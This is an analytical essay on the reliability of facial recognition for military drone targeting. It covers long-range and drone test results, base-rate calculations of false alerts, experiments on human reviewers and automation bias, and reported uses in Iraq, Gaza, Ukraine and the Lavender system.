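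FarSight did better here than in its developers' own tests, where it missed 44.9% even when it also used gait and body shape. That may be because the database here was easier. Liu and colleagues found that this database, which included mugshot-like pictures, often gave better results than their usual one. A force might therefore gain more from one good frontal photograph than from dozens of casual ones.

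NIST planned to publish a full report in 2025 but does not appear to have done so.

Good results on ordinary photographs also don't show which software will work best at a distance. *GaitFace* (2026), which presents a collection of long-range recordings, tested four face recognition models and described standard designs as "practically ineffective" at its long range. The smallest model outperformed a much larger one that the researchers had chosen for its accuracy. NIST's finding that recognition is possible at 300 metres does not contradict this, because lenses and software differ. But an army can't assume its own equipment will do as well.

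### What happens when the camera flies

FarSight's main results combine videos from drones and distant ground cameras. Zhang and Günther separated the two, using a different face recognition network on difficult BRIAR videos. They set a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 and took one face from each video.

| Videos | Share of true matches found |
| --- | --- |
| Close range | 0.445 |
| Up to 300 metres | 0.368 |
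| Over 300 metres | 0.338 |
| From drones | 0.135 |

The last group contains all the drone videos, whatever their range, so the fall from 0.445 to 0.135 can't be attributed to distance alone, as Zhang and Günther do. The share found fell by about a quarter between close range and beyond 300 metres, and in the drone videos it was less than half the long-range figure. Steep angles and camera movement are likely reasons, though the test doesn't separate them. Taking a single face from each video also made the task harder, since most modern systems combine several frames.

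The same network found 95% of true matches in the most distant pictures in SCface, another surveillance collection, at the same false match rate. That test had only 43 people, and none of its cameras were airborne. A supplier could truthfully advertise either 95% or 13.5% as the software's performance on poor pictures.

Drone tests also tend to be small. Aykac and colleagues' 2024 evaluation included 238 drone clips of 44 people, and they said drones had not yet been a key focus. Vazgecen, Sestito and colleagues (2026), in *Non-frontal face recognition using GANs and memristor-based classifiers*, used an existing set of 1,364 pictures of 11 people. A drone camera took the elevated shots from 2 to 17 metres away. The researchers simulated the low-power chip that would run the recognition software on board.

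The software identified the right person in 69.9% of pictures taken from 3 metres up, 50.6% from 4 metres and 40.5% from 5 metres. Random guessing would have been right about 9% of the time. The distances along the ground were the same at each height, so the steeper angle is the most likely cause of the drop in accuracy. The camera looks down at a face at about 60 degrees when it is 5 metres up and 2 metres away along the ground.

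The researchers then used a second network to turn each picture into an artificial frontal view, which raised accuracy to about 73% at all three heights. The gain was large for pictures taken from 5 metres up, but everyone tested was among the 11 people enrolled in the software, so the test couldn't show what happens with a stranger. A network trained to generate a few known faces might make a passer-by look like one of them, and the matcher would then detect a resemblance that wasn't in the original picture.

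*A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control* (Salih, Chaabeni and Aït Oufroukh, 2026) tested the same face matcher on still pictures and in flight, and separated the effect of the pictures from that of the match threshold. The drone, an 87-gram indoor model, obeys hand gestures only while it recognises its operator's face.

| Condition | Threshold | Operator missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
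| Still pictures | 0.18 | 0.32% |
| In flight | 0.18 | 7.3% |
| In flight, each frame judged separately | 0.55 | 35.1% |
| In flight, with smoothing across frames | 0.55 | 19.3% |

With the threshold unchanged, moving from still pictures to flight increased misses about 23-fold. That ratio is rough because the test had only 76 still pictures of the operator, so a single miss would have been 1.3% of them. The researchers couldn't say how much of the increase came from compression, blur, lighting or the way their software cropped faces.

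Raising the threshold to the level the drone used increased misses again, from 7.3% to 35.1%. The researchers chose the stricter setting because letting the wrong person control the drone is worse than making the operator repeat a gesture.

In a separate test on the ground, the system accepted 80% to 95% of frames at distances up to 1.5 metres, but almost none from 2 metres. At that distance the face detector began mistaking parts of the background for faces. The matcher rejected them, but the rest of the system still received a signal that a face was present.

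These numbers come from one cheap indoor drone and one operator, so they don't show how a military drone with a stabilised long lens would perform. There is also little data on strangers. When the software judged each frame separately, it accepted no stranger in 20 trials. Smoothing kept the operator's authorisation in force until the score had stayed low for three frames. This halved the misses, but it also let the system accept strangers in 5.6% of their frames, presumably in some cases because the operator's authorisation was still in force.

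A targeting drone could make a similar mistake if it keeps a name attached to a person after one good match. Liu and colleagues found that a standard tracker could swap people's identities when they crossed in front of one another, and that also comparing their appearance reduced these swaps. If the commander walks behind the shopkeeper and the tracker swaps them, the drone may follow and strike the shopkeeper under the commander's name. A test of the face matcher alone would record no error, because the original match was correct.

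### Why field results and laboratory results are hard to compare

BRIAR researchers often report verification at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, and Aykac and colleagues used 1 in 100 for some of their combined results. NIST's tests on good photographs use 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. ROC, a face recognition company, argued in a talk at a NIST conference that even 1 in a million may no longer be strict enough for comparing products on such photographs, and that testers should test at 1 in 10 million or lower.

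FarSight's 83.1% is therefore not comparable with the best mugshot software's 99.8%. FarSight had much worse pictures, and its threshold let through 100 times as many false matches. If it had to meet the same limit on false matches as the mugshot software, it would miss more people.

A simple model gives a rough estimate of how many more true pairs a stricter threshold would reject. Suppose the scores for pairs of strangers and for true pairs follow bell curves of the same width. A false match rate of 1 in 1,000 puts the threshold 3.1 standard deviations above the strangers' average. For 83.1% of true pairs to pass, their average must be about 4.05 standard deviations above the strangers'. Tightening the false match rate to 1 in a million raises the threshold to 4.75 standard deviations, and only 24% of true pairs would still pass.

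The real fall would probably be less steep. FarSight's watchlist search ran at a rate of roughly 1 in 88,000, where the model predicts it would find 43% of listed people, but it found 55%. The published results are not enough to work out the true figure at 1 in a million. Measuring it directly would take millions of comparisons between strangers, preferably strangers who resemble the people the drone will see.

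Some field tests are strict. NIST's long-range search compared each person with 48,000 others and allowed false alerts in 1% of searches, or about one false match per 4.8 million comparisons. That is stricter than FarSight's 1 in 1,000, even though 1% looks looser. NIST's test of FarSight also allowed false alerts in 1% of searches, but its database held only about 560 people, so it allowed one false match per 56,000 comparisons, about 86 times the rate in the long-range search.

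A force choosing software should ask for the miss rate on pictures from its own cameras, at the false match rate it intends to use. If the supplier has tested only at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, the force does not know how the system performs at a stricter setting.

### Disguise and deception

The people in all these tests aren't trying to defeat the software, but people on a watchlist in war have a strong reason to try. Hom and colleagues list evasion among the things NIST's video evaluation did not cover.

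Grother distinguishes evasion, in which people try not to match their own stored picture, from spoofing, in which they try to match someone else's. Evasion mainly causes misses, but it also endangers civilians indirectly. If commanders hid their faces, a drone's system would match them less often, but it would match civilians who look like them as often as before. A larger share of its matches would then be false, even though its false match rate had not changed.

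Few people would want to look like someone on a list of targets, but a fighter might try to pass as a nurse on a list of people to spare. An informant could also deceive the force without disguising anyone, by supplying a rival's photograph under a commander's name.

Phones and border gates can check that a real face is in front of the camera, sometimes by prompting the person to respond, for example by turning their head. A drone 300 metres away can't use such prompts. Faces are also easier to copy than fingerprints because, as Grother notes, anyone can photograph a face in public or find one on social media.

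An army can test its software against people who are trying to deceive it, but the result will hold only for the tricks those people tried. Opponents can watch which of their members the drones find, then adapt their tactics. A miss rate measured before a war may therefore be out of date within months.

A covered face is also poor evidence that someone is hiding. Civilians cover their faces against dust, cold and smoke, or for religious reasons. If the software can't find a usable face, the operator learns nothing about who the person is, and the failure is no reason to treat them as a fighter.

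## From an error rate to the chance of striking a civilian

An operator who sees a name on the screen needs to know how likely the match is to be correct. To estimate that, the operator needs to know the false match rate, how long the watchlist is, how many people the camera has scanned and roughly how many of them are on the list.

### From one comparison to a whole search

Take software with a false match rate of *f* and a passer-by who is on no list. When the software compares him with one stored face, the chance that it correctly rejects him is 1 − *f*. With *N* faces on the watchlist, it has to reject him *N* times. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that it does so every time is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The false alert rate is the chance that it fails at least once:

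1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

When *N* × *f* is far below 1, the result is close to *N* × *f*, so a list ten times as long produces about ten times as many false alerts. With one name on the list, the false alert rate is *f*.

NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* derives this formula but warns that it does not apply to a "significant minority" of search algorithms. Some of these keep the false alert rate roughly constant as the list grows.

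The formula is approximate even for ordinary algorithms. *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch, 2021) tested it with an open-source matcher and photographs of about 13,000 people, and found that it somewhat overestimated false alerts. One likely reason is that false matches cluster. A search of a man with a common sort of face may produce four false matches, but it counts as one false alert.

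The formula did predict the differences between groups very well. In single comparisons, the matcher mistook one woman for another almost four times as often as it mistook one man for another, and it rarely confused men with women. But when men made up 90% of the list, they had the higher false alert rate, and a list of fighters is likely to be at least 90% male.

### Ten thousand people in a market town

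In this example, a drone searches 10,000 people against a watchlist of 1,000. Five of the people searched are on the list, and the software finds 70% of the listed people it scans. These numbers are illustrative, as is the value of 0.00003 for *f*, although NIST uses that overall rate when it compares groups.

The false alert rate is 1 − 0.99997^1,000, or about 3%. That produces about 295 false alerts among the 9,995 people who are not on the list. The software also finds an average of 3.5 of the five listed people. So only about 1% of the alerts are correct, even though the software ignores 97% of the people who aren't on the list.

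The reason is the low base rate, which is the share of people searched who are on the list. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) uses the odds form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds before the alert by the hit rate divided by the false alert rate. Here the odds that a passer-by is on the list start at 5 to 9,995, or about 1 to 2,000. Dividing 70% by 3% gives a multiplier of about 24, so an alert raises the odds to only about 1 to 84.

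Lawyers use the term "prosecutor's fallacy" for the inference that a match must be right because false matches are rare. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025), a paper on airline passenger screening, calls for the legal community to understand base rates better. The same advice applies to anyone who reviews a targeting system.

If the software confuses local people with each other ten times as often, *f* rises to 0.0003. The false alert rate is then about 26%, so the town produces about 2,590 false alerts. Roughly one alert in 740 is right. One algorithm in NIST's tests confused young Ghanaian men with each other at more than 20 times its overall rate, so a tenfold increase isn't extreme.

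Police forces have done far better than this. A police camera in Ilford, east London, scanned about 18,000 faces in January 2026 against a list of 16,843 people. All 12 alerts were correct, according to the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). At an *f* of 0.00003, the formula would have predicted more than 7,000 false alerts, so either the police ran the software at a much stricter setting or its searches don't follow the formula.

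Even a very low false alert rate doesn't guarantee that alerts are right. The Metropolitan Police reported false alerts for 0.0003% of more than three million faces, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The British Transport Police had about the same rate at London stations, with one false alert from over 330,000 faces. But that false alert was their only alert, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

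Forces also report error rates with different denominators. In a trial in Western Australia, nine of 292 alerts, or about 3%, were incorrect, according to EconoTimes' *Western Australia Facial Recognition Trial Reports 122 Arrests, Alert Links Unspecified*. In the market town, 3% is the share of searches of unlisted people that produce a false alert, and 99% of alerts are wrong.

A drone would have difficulty matching the police results. FarSight, the long-range system described earlier, found 55% of listed people when its developers allowed false alerts in 1% of searches. At those rates, scanning the same town would produce about 100 false alerts and fewer than three correct ones.

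Raising the threshold would help, but it would have to go up a long way. For 95% of the alerts in the town to be right, *f* would have to be about 1 in 54 million, assuming the software still found 70% of the listed people at the stricter setting.

A force may also have the wrong value for *f*. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (Dai, Taha and colleagues, 2026) found that people in one large set of test photographs often also appeared in the photographs used to train the software, which had learned to tell them apart. When the researchers removed these people from the test, the threshold needed for a false match rate of one in a million rose from 0.34 to 0.53, and the miss rate at the required threshold rose from 1.4% to 19.1%. The training photographs came largely from lists of celebrities, so people in the market town are unlikely to be in them. A force that used the 0.34 threshold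 there would get more false matches than it expected.

### One man expected at a house

Now suppose an informant has said the commander will be at a house at noon. The software compares the face of each person there only with his. There is an 80% chance that he is there, and if he is, the software finds him 70% of the time. Twenty other people are there whether or not he is. These numbers are also illustrative.

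In 100 such operations, the software would correctly find him 56 times. At an *f* of 0.00003, it would give only 0.06 false alerts for the 20 other people over the 100 operations, so fewer than one alert in 900 would be wrong. Poor pictures and a close resemblance among the people there might raise *f* to 0.01. The software would then give 20 false alerts, and about one alert in four would be wrong.

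| Illustrative case | False match rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Town, 10,000 people searched once | 0.00003 | 3.5 | 295 | 1.2% |
| Town, faces the software confuses more | 0.0003 | 3.5 | 2,590 | 0.13% |
| House, 100 operations | 0.00003 | 56 | 0.06 | 99.9% |
| House, poor conditions | 0.01 | 56 | 20 | 74% |

The same software, with the same false match rate, is almost worthless in the town and highly dependable at the house, because the informant's tip cut the list from 1,000 names to one, reduced the number of strangers from 9,995 to 20, and made it likely that the wanted man is there. The force therefore needs to know what kind of search a supplier is assuming when it promises that "99% of matches are correct".

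The 80% chance that the commander is present is the least certain number in the example, because nobody can measure an informant's reliability as precisely as a false match rate. If the real chance is 10%, the good matcher is still wrong in only about one alert in 120, while the poor one is wrong in about three in four. The less accurate the software, the more the operator depends on the tip to avoid a mistaken identification.

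Relatives can also make false alerts common in the favourable case. If one of the 20 people is the commander's brother, and the software wrongly matches him to the commander 30% of the time, about a third of all alerts are false even when *f* is 0.00003 for the other 19.

### What a score of 0.81 means

A higher similarity score is stronger evidence of a match, but NIST warns against reading it as a probability. To turn a score into a probability, an analyst needs to know how often that score occurs when the two pictures show the same person, how often it occurs when they show different people, and how likely a match was before the comparison.

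*PIC-Score* (Neto, Sequeira and colleagues, 2022) does this by learning the two frequencies from training data and assuming that a match and a non-match were equally likely to begin with. On four sets of photographs, its estimates were usually close to the share of decisions that were correct. The paper also tested a method that derives confidence from the error rate at the nearest threshold, which was strongly overconfident in every test because an error rate describes the whole system, not a single comparison.

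Equal starting odds are a reasonable default for a laboratory, and Neto and colleagues say that users can replace them with odds that suit the application. In targeting, the choice of starting odds can determine whether a match is probably right. Assume, for illustration, that a score of 0.81 is 1,000 times as common when two pictures show the same person as when they show different people. With equal starting odds, the match is 99.9% likely to be right. At the house, where the starting odds that any given person is the commander are 0.8 to 20, the probability is about 98%. In the town, where only five of the ten million possible pairings of a passer-by with a list entry are correct, it is about 0.05%.

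A display that converts scores to percentages could therefore be more dangerous than one that shows raw scores, unless somebody sets the starting odds for each mission. An operator is more likely to question an unexplained 0.81 than a figure of 99.9%.

### Several frames of the same face

An operator watching drone video might see the commander's name appear in five frames in a row. The error rates for those frames can be multiplied only if the errors are independent. In that case, with a false match rate of 0.009 per frame, five false matches in a row would happen about once in 17 billion tries.

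But the frames aren't independent, because false matches come mainly from anatomical similarity, as NIST notes. If the shopkeeper looks like the commander in one frame, he will probably look like him in the next. Suppose that one stranger in 100 resembles the commander so closely that the software matches him in 90% of frames, and that no other stranger ever matches. The false match rate per frame is again 0.009, but about one stranger in 170 would match in all five frames.

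Extra frames do help against blur, glare or a bad angle, which can change from one moment to the next. They also give the software more chances to find the right man. But if the system raises an alert whenever a single frame passes the threshold, each stranger also has more chances to be matched.

Neto and colleagues' method for combining several pictures multiplies the evidence from each one as if the scores were independent. If one frame makes a match nine times as likely as not, the method gives a figure of 729 for three such frames. If the three frames are nearly identical pictures of one man, the true figure may be little more than nine.

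Tests have a similar problem, because the same people appear in many of the comparisons. Dai and colleagues examined a widely used benchmark with 15.6 million comparisons between different people and found that they were equivalent to only about 1.2 to 2.7 million independent ones, depending on the threshold. More pictures of the same people would have added comparisons but no new pairs of people. In the case of the man by the car, the operator may learn more from a second source, such as an intercepted call that places the commander elsewhere, than from another hundred frames.

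### Who the wrong person is

A false alert does not always point at a civilian. If 200 of the 9,995 unlisted people in the town are fighters, and the software is no more likely to match them than anyone else, about six of the 295 false alerts will fall on fighters and 289 on civilians. If ten of the 20 other people at the house are bodyguards whom the force could lawfully attack, about 13% of alerts in the poor conditions would point at a civilian, instead of 26%. The bodyguards could account for more than half of the false alerts if they are men of the commander's age and the others are mostly women and children.

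When a force assesses its checks, it shouldn't count mistaken strikes on bodyguards as successes. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) argues that a belief about someone's status can be correct but unjustified. In its example, a soldier decides that a person is a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières is treating them. The person is a civilian, but the soldier was right by luck, because the organisation also treats combatants. The same reasoning applies to an operator who fires at someone misidentified as the commander and hits a bodyguard. The strike killed no civilian, but another mistake made in the same way could kill one.

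The figures for the town and the house also leave out correct matches to civilians whom analysts have wrongly listed as fighters.

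## Experiments on people who check a machine's match

The most commonly proposed safeguard against false alerts is a human check, in which an operator compares the two faces and approves or rejects the match before anyone fires. Its value depends on how often the operator approves false matches and rejects correct ones. Psychologists have studied both mistakes, mostly with volunteers and good photographs rather than soldiers and drone video.

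### Where the 97.53% figure comes from

In *The use of facial recognition for targeting under international law*, the lawyers Rosenzweig and Pacholska see little need for a human check once software outperforms people. They put human accuracy at 97.53%, citing Biometric Update's *Ping An Technology developing AI face recognition technology with record results* (2017). That article reports a Chinese company's test score and gives 97.53% as the accuracy of "human eye recognition", without naming a source for the figure.

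The number matches a result that computer scientists published in 2009. They took 6,000 pairs of photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of web pictures that includes many public figures. They paid people online to say whether each pair showed the same person, and averaged ten people's answers for each pair.

| What the viewers saw | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| The whole photograph | 99.20% |
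| The face, with most of the rest blacked out | 97.53% |
| Everything except the face | 94.27% |

People did well even without seeing the face, because hair, clothing and background gave so much away.

The 97.53% therefore measures the pooled judgement of ten people, some of whom may have recognised the celebrities. A drone operator may be working alone and has probably never met the man on the screen. Software also shows an operator only the strangers who look most like somebody on the watchlist, whereas the mismatched web pairs were not chosen for their resemblance. *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, the collection's home page, warns that performance on pairs is a very poor guide to performance in searches, and that many groups are not well represented in the collection.

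The figure is also a low standard for software. Software that wrongly matched 2.47% of pairs of strangers would produce about 25 false matches for every passer-by it compared with a list of 1,000 names. Ping An's software had already scored 99.60% on the same collection in 2017.

### How well people match strangers

Most people recognise their friends easily but are much worse at matching photographs of strangers. According to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, the average person gets 10% to 30% of such judgements wrong, depending on the test. Individual accuracy ranges from barely above chance to nearly perfect.

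Years of experience don't seem to help. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) asked passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else, and they did no better than the general population on a standard test.

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) reports the experiment closest to reviewing a machine's matches. Software searched more than a million Australian passport photographs for the eight faces most like each applicant's. In half of these lists, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to find the applicant or say that the applicant was absent.

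| Group | People tested | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who review such lists at work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Somebody who answered "absent" every time would have scored 50%. Among the passport staff, individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%.

In an earlier study that used hand-assembled line-ups of ten good photographs, people were wrong about 30% of the time. Ageing explains part of the difference, since the passport photographs were taken up to ten years apart. But people did just as badly when the applicant was absent, so White and colleagues concluded that the software had found more convincing lookalikes by searching so many faces. A drone can also find convincing lookalikes this way, even with a short watchlist. If it compares 10,000 passers-by with 500 listed people,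 it makes five million comparisons, and the operator sees only the closest matches.

An operator who checks one proposed match has an easier task than someone choosing among eight faces, but drone pictures are much worse than passport photographs. The 69.1% therefore can't be used to predict how well examiners would do in war. Their mistakes are more informative, because they picked the wrong person less often than the other groups, though they overlooked the applicant just as often. In a strike, picking the wrong person means killing someone other than the target. However, earlier studies found that examiners' advantage is clearest when they have good images and plenty of time.

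Some people without this training, whom psychologists call super-recognisers, are exceptionally good at matching faces. A force would have to find them by testing, because people judge their own ability poorly. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) found a correlation of only 0.34 between participants' estimates of their accuracy and their actual scores. One test in *Selecting police super-recognisers* would suit the purpose well, because a checker is most useful on the faces the software gets wrong. Its 53 pairs, each a selfie and a passport photograph, come from the images that were hardest for face recognition algorithms.

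People also generally make more mistakes with faces of another ethnicity than with their own. In the passport experiment, however, participants did slightly better with non-white applicants (52.3% correct) than with white ones (48.1%). White and colleagues had not designed the experiment to test this, but they suggest the difference arose because the software had more white faces from which to pick lookalikes, since about three quarters of Australian passport holders are white. A foreign operator could have both difficulties, judging faces from an unfamiliar group in a town where many local men resemble the men on the list.

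### When people see the software's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's answer. In Hua, Hancock and Carragher's *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), 129 people saw pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. They judged whether each pair showed the same person, saw a simulated face recognition system's answer, and then gave a final answer without seeing the faces again. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

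The system raised people's accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%. They would have reached 92.3% by copying it every time, so they must have overruled many of its correct answers.

Participants also changed correct answers to agree with the system when it was wrong. The system was wrong on six pairs, and the 129 participants made this change in 138 of the 774 cases. Accuracy on those pairs fell by 44% when people had seen the faces for two seconds and by 31% when they had seen them for ten. The difference between the two time limits was not statistically significant, but with only two system errors at each limit, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. People who had called their first answer a guess were the most likely to switch.

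Telling people to ignore the system may not stop it from influencing them. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, on-screen labels such as "same" and "different" swayed people even though the researchers had told them to disregard the labels. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* found a stronger influence when masks covered part of the face. An operator may therefore rely more on the software when a man's scarf covers part of his face, even though the software then has less of the face to analyze.

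The way a system presents its answer also affects the people checking it. Mueller and colleagues used a real system that made no errors on the study's 160 pairs, and told participants that it had been over 99.9% accurate on earlier pairs. One group of 54 people saw the system's similarity scores and the match threshold, while another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". Accuracy improved by about the same amount in both groups, and nobody reached 100%. But people who saw only the answer became more inclined to say "match", and their confidence rose as much on borderline pairs as on clear ones. Those who saw the scores were more cautious near the threshold, which favours showing operators the score beside the threshold.

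Only 16 of those 160 pairs showed different people, to reflect how rare impostors are at real borders. Mismatches are easier to overlook when they are rare. Mueller and colleagues cite a previous experiment in which people missed about a quarter of the mismatches when half the pairs were mismatched, but nearly half of the mismatches when only a tenth of the pairs were. In the earlier example of one man expected at a house, fewer than one alert in 900 was wrong when the software worked well. An operator might approve hundreds of correct matches before seeing a false one, and would have little reason to expect it.

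### Experiments on military decisions

In Holbrook, Holman and colleagues' *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), participants had to tell enemy fighters from civilians in uncertain images and decide whether to kill. A robot then agreed or disagreed. Its disagreements were random, yet participants reversed their identifications in response. They trusted a more human-like robot only modestly more. The killing was simulated, so the experiments can't show how people would behave if a mistake could kill someone.

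In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

Across all the trials analysed, including those in which the AI's advice was right, cadets switched to wrong advice in 3.9% and the public in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. Cadets switched almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, but this description made almost no difference to the public.

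This is encouraging, but training is only one possible cause. Kahn and colleagues surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% correct in practice, while the public got 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two choices.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. They interpret this as algorithm aversion, or trusting a machine too little, but the figures probably exaggerate it because the study counted people as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it. The analysis covers 516 cadet trials, close to the 524 expected if it included every easier round with AI advice. It therefore seems to include cadets who were right from the start and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate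 distrust from confidence in a first answer.

Operators who trust a machine too little can also cause deaths. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner in 1988 and shot it down. A comparable mistake in face matching would be to ignore a very low similarity score because an informant seemed certain.

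### Why a worse judge can still help

Human–machine teams often do worse than the machine alone, which might seem to prove the lawyers right. But those experiments let people overrule the machine in both directions. If an operator can only reject matches, the check can't add a false match. It can only remove some of them, at the cost of losing some correct ones. (The force could squander this benefit by lowering the match threshold because it trusts the operator to catch the extra errors.)

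Suppose an operator rejects 70% of false matches and approves 80% of correct ones. At the house in poor conditions, the operator would approve about 45 of the 56 correct alerts and 6 of the 20 false ones, so 88% of approved matches would be correct, compared with 74% of alerts before checking. In the market town, with 3.5 correct alerts and 295 false ones, the share would rise only from about 1% to 3%. For 95% of approved matches there to be correct, the operator could wrongly approve only about one false match in 2,000, and nothing in the experiments suggests that people can do this.

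An operator who is no better than the software can still be useful, but only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 1,000 and the operator wrongly accepts one in ten. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about one pair in 10,000. But if the pairs the software wrongly matches are also hard for people, the operator might accept seven in ten of them, and both would be wrong about one pair in about 1,400.

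People and the software probably make some of the same errors. Mueller and colleagues asked another 111 people to rate how similar the faces in each pair looked. The correlation between these ratings and the software's scores was 0.54 for pictures of the same person and 0.43 for pictures of different people. The second correlation matters more for false matches, but it was based on only 16 pairs and was not statistically significant.

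People may also fail to use their independent judgement. Mueller and colleagues describe an experiment that varied whether the software erred on pairs that people found easy or hard. People using the software did no better when it erred on the easy pairs, even though they should have been able to spot more of those errors.

One remedy is to collect the human and machine judgements before either can influence the other. According to Hua and colleagues, earlier studies found that a statistical combination of independent human and machine judgements can be more accurate than either alone. A force could use a simpler rule in which an operator's initial answer of "different" stops the strike until new evidence arrives. This rule would have preserved the correct objections that people in Hua's experiment abandoned after the system declared a match. It would also block many correct matches, since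 about a third of people's unaided answers in the experiment were wrong.

An operator who sees only alerts knows that the software has declared each pair a match. To keep the operator's judgement independent, the force would have to mix in pairs that the software had rejected. This would also make mismatches common enough for operators to look out for them. Checking the extra pairs takes longer, but a force that planned a strike days ahead would usually have enough time.

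### What a person can notice besides the face

Having an operator compare the two faces again may no longer be worth the delay once the software makes so few errors that the operator rejects far more correct matches than false ones.

A person can question whether a face match should decide the matter at all. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* gives this as one reason to keep people involved in identifying others, along with handling cases where the software fails. In targeting, an operator might notice raised hands, or see the supposed commander opening a shop while customers greet him by another name.

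An operator needs time to notice such things. The passport reviewers had 18 seconds just to compare faces, and some disputed reports say whole target reviews in Gaza took 20 seconds. The operator also needs a usable picture of the scene, because a screen showing two cropped faces leaves out the man's hands, the customers and the shop.

The operator also needs information that is independent of the match. The commander's file doesn't provide this, because it describes the commander whether or not this man is him, and reading it can bias the operator. One person could compare the faces without seeing the file while another watched the live video for signs of surrender or a mistake. None of these experiments measured how often people notice such signs while reviewing a match, so a force that relies on reviewers to notice them would need to test how often they do.

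## What is known from systems used in war and policing

Armies have matched fingerprints, irises and faces for more than twenty years, mostly to decide whom to stop or detain. They publish very little about how often the matches are wrong. British police forces publish much more, so the best measurements from real streets come from policing.

### Fingerprints and irises in Iraq and Afghanistan

American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan used handheld devices to record the fingerprints, irises and faces of detainees, job applicants and villagers, and to check people they stopped against a watchlist. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies for Congress, reported that since 2008 the Department of Defense had used biometrics and forensics to capture or kill 1,700 people and to keep 92,000 off its bases.

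The figure of 1,700 combines captures with killings, so it does not show how many attacks depended on a biometric match. It also does not show how many people the military captured or killed by mistake.

These devices worked in much easier conditions than a drone would. Soldiers held them up to people who were standing still and under guard. A fingerprint on a bomb fragment also connects a person to the bomb, whereas a face match only identifies the person. The record therefore supports using biometrics for detention much more than it supports firing at someone identified by their face from the air.

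### Checkpoints in Gaza

The legal researcher Emelie Andersin collects the evidence on Gaza in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*. In November 2023, the UN's humanitarian office reported that soldiers had ordered displaced Palestinians to show their identity cards and undergo what appeared to be a face scan. The research group Forensic Architecture later identified checkpoints with remotely controlled biometric cameras. Whistleblowers said that the facial recognition software had flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants, and that soldiers had wrongly arrested and interrogated them.

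The programme's existence is therefore better established than its error rate, which nobody outside the military can calculate because no public source gives the number of people scanned or the number wrongly detained.

Soldiers held and questioned one of the people detained, the poet Mosab Abu Toha, for two days before releasing him, and he spoke publicly about it. Unnamed Israeli officials told the New York Times that cameras had recognised his face and that his name was on a list of wanted people. If the officials are right, the software identified him correctly, and the mistake was in the list.

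The newspaper also reported that an Israeli intelligence unit used Google Photos to pick out faces in crowds and grainy drone footage. This use of facial recognition is closer to targeting than its use at checkpoints is, but drone footage can help plan an arrest as well as a strike.

### Clearview in Ukraine

Ukraine's defence ministry began using Clearview AI's software in March 2022, according to Reuters. The software searches photographs the company has gathered from the internet, including more than 2 billion from VKontakte, a Russian social network. Ukrainian officials confirmed using it to identify dead Russian soldiers and inform their families. Time magazine reported in 2023 that they had identified more than 230,000 Russian soldiers and officials.

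This evidence comes from named officials and the company, and it concerns identification and investigation, not attacks. The figure of 230,000 counts all the names that searches produced, whether or not they were right. A search this large needs extremely strict settings, because even a false match rate of one in a billion would produce an average of two false matches when one face is compared with 2 billion pictures. Investigators can check a dead soldier's name against documents or ask the family, but they would have fewer ways to check the name of a living man seen from a drone.

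### What Lavender's 10% error rate means

Lavender, an Israeli system, reportedly gave each Palestinian in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Its developers trained it on data about known members, and it searched for people with similar patterns of communication or with devices that militants had used. It was therefore not mainly a face recognition system. Andersin discusses what face recognition could add to Lavender but does not establish that the two were connected.

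Almost everything publicly known about Lavender comes from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said it was used to help select targets and marked at least 37,000 people in the first six weeks of the war, about 10% of them wrongly. By their account, when the target was a supposed junior militant, the review before a strike sometimes amounted to checking that he was male, which would catch few mistakes if nearly everyone the system marked was a man. One officer reported spending 20 seconds on each target.

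According to +972, the 10% error rate came from a hand check of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. Reviewers judged that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas. If the same error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone would give a range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000.

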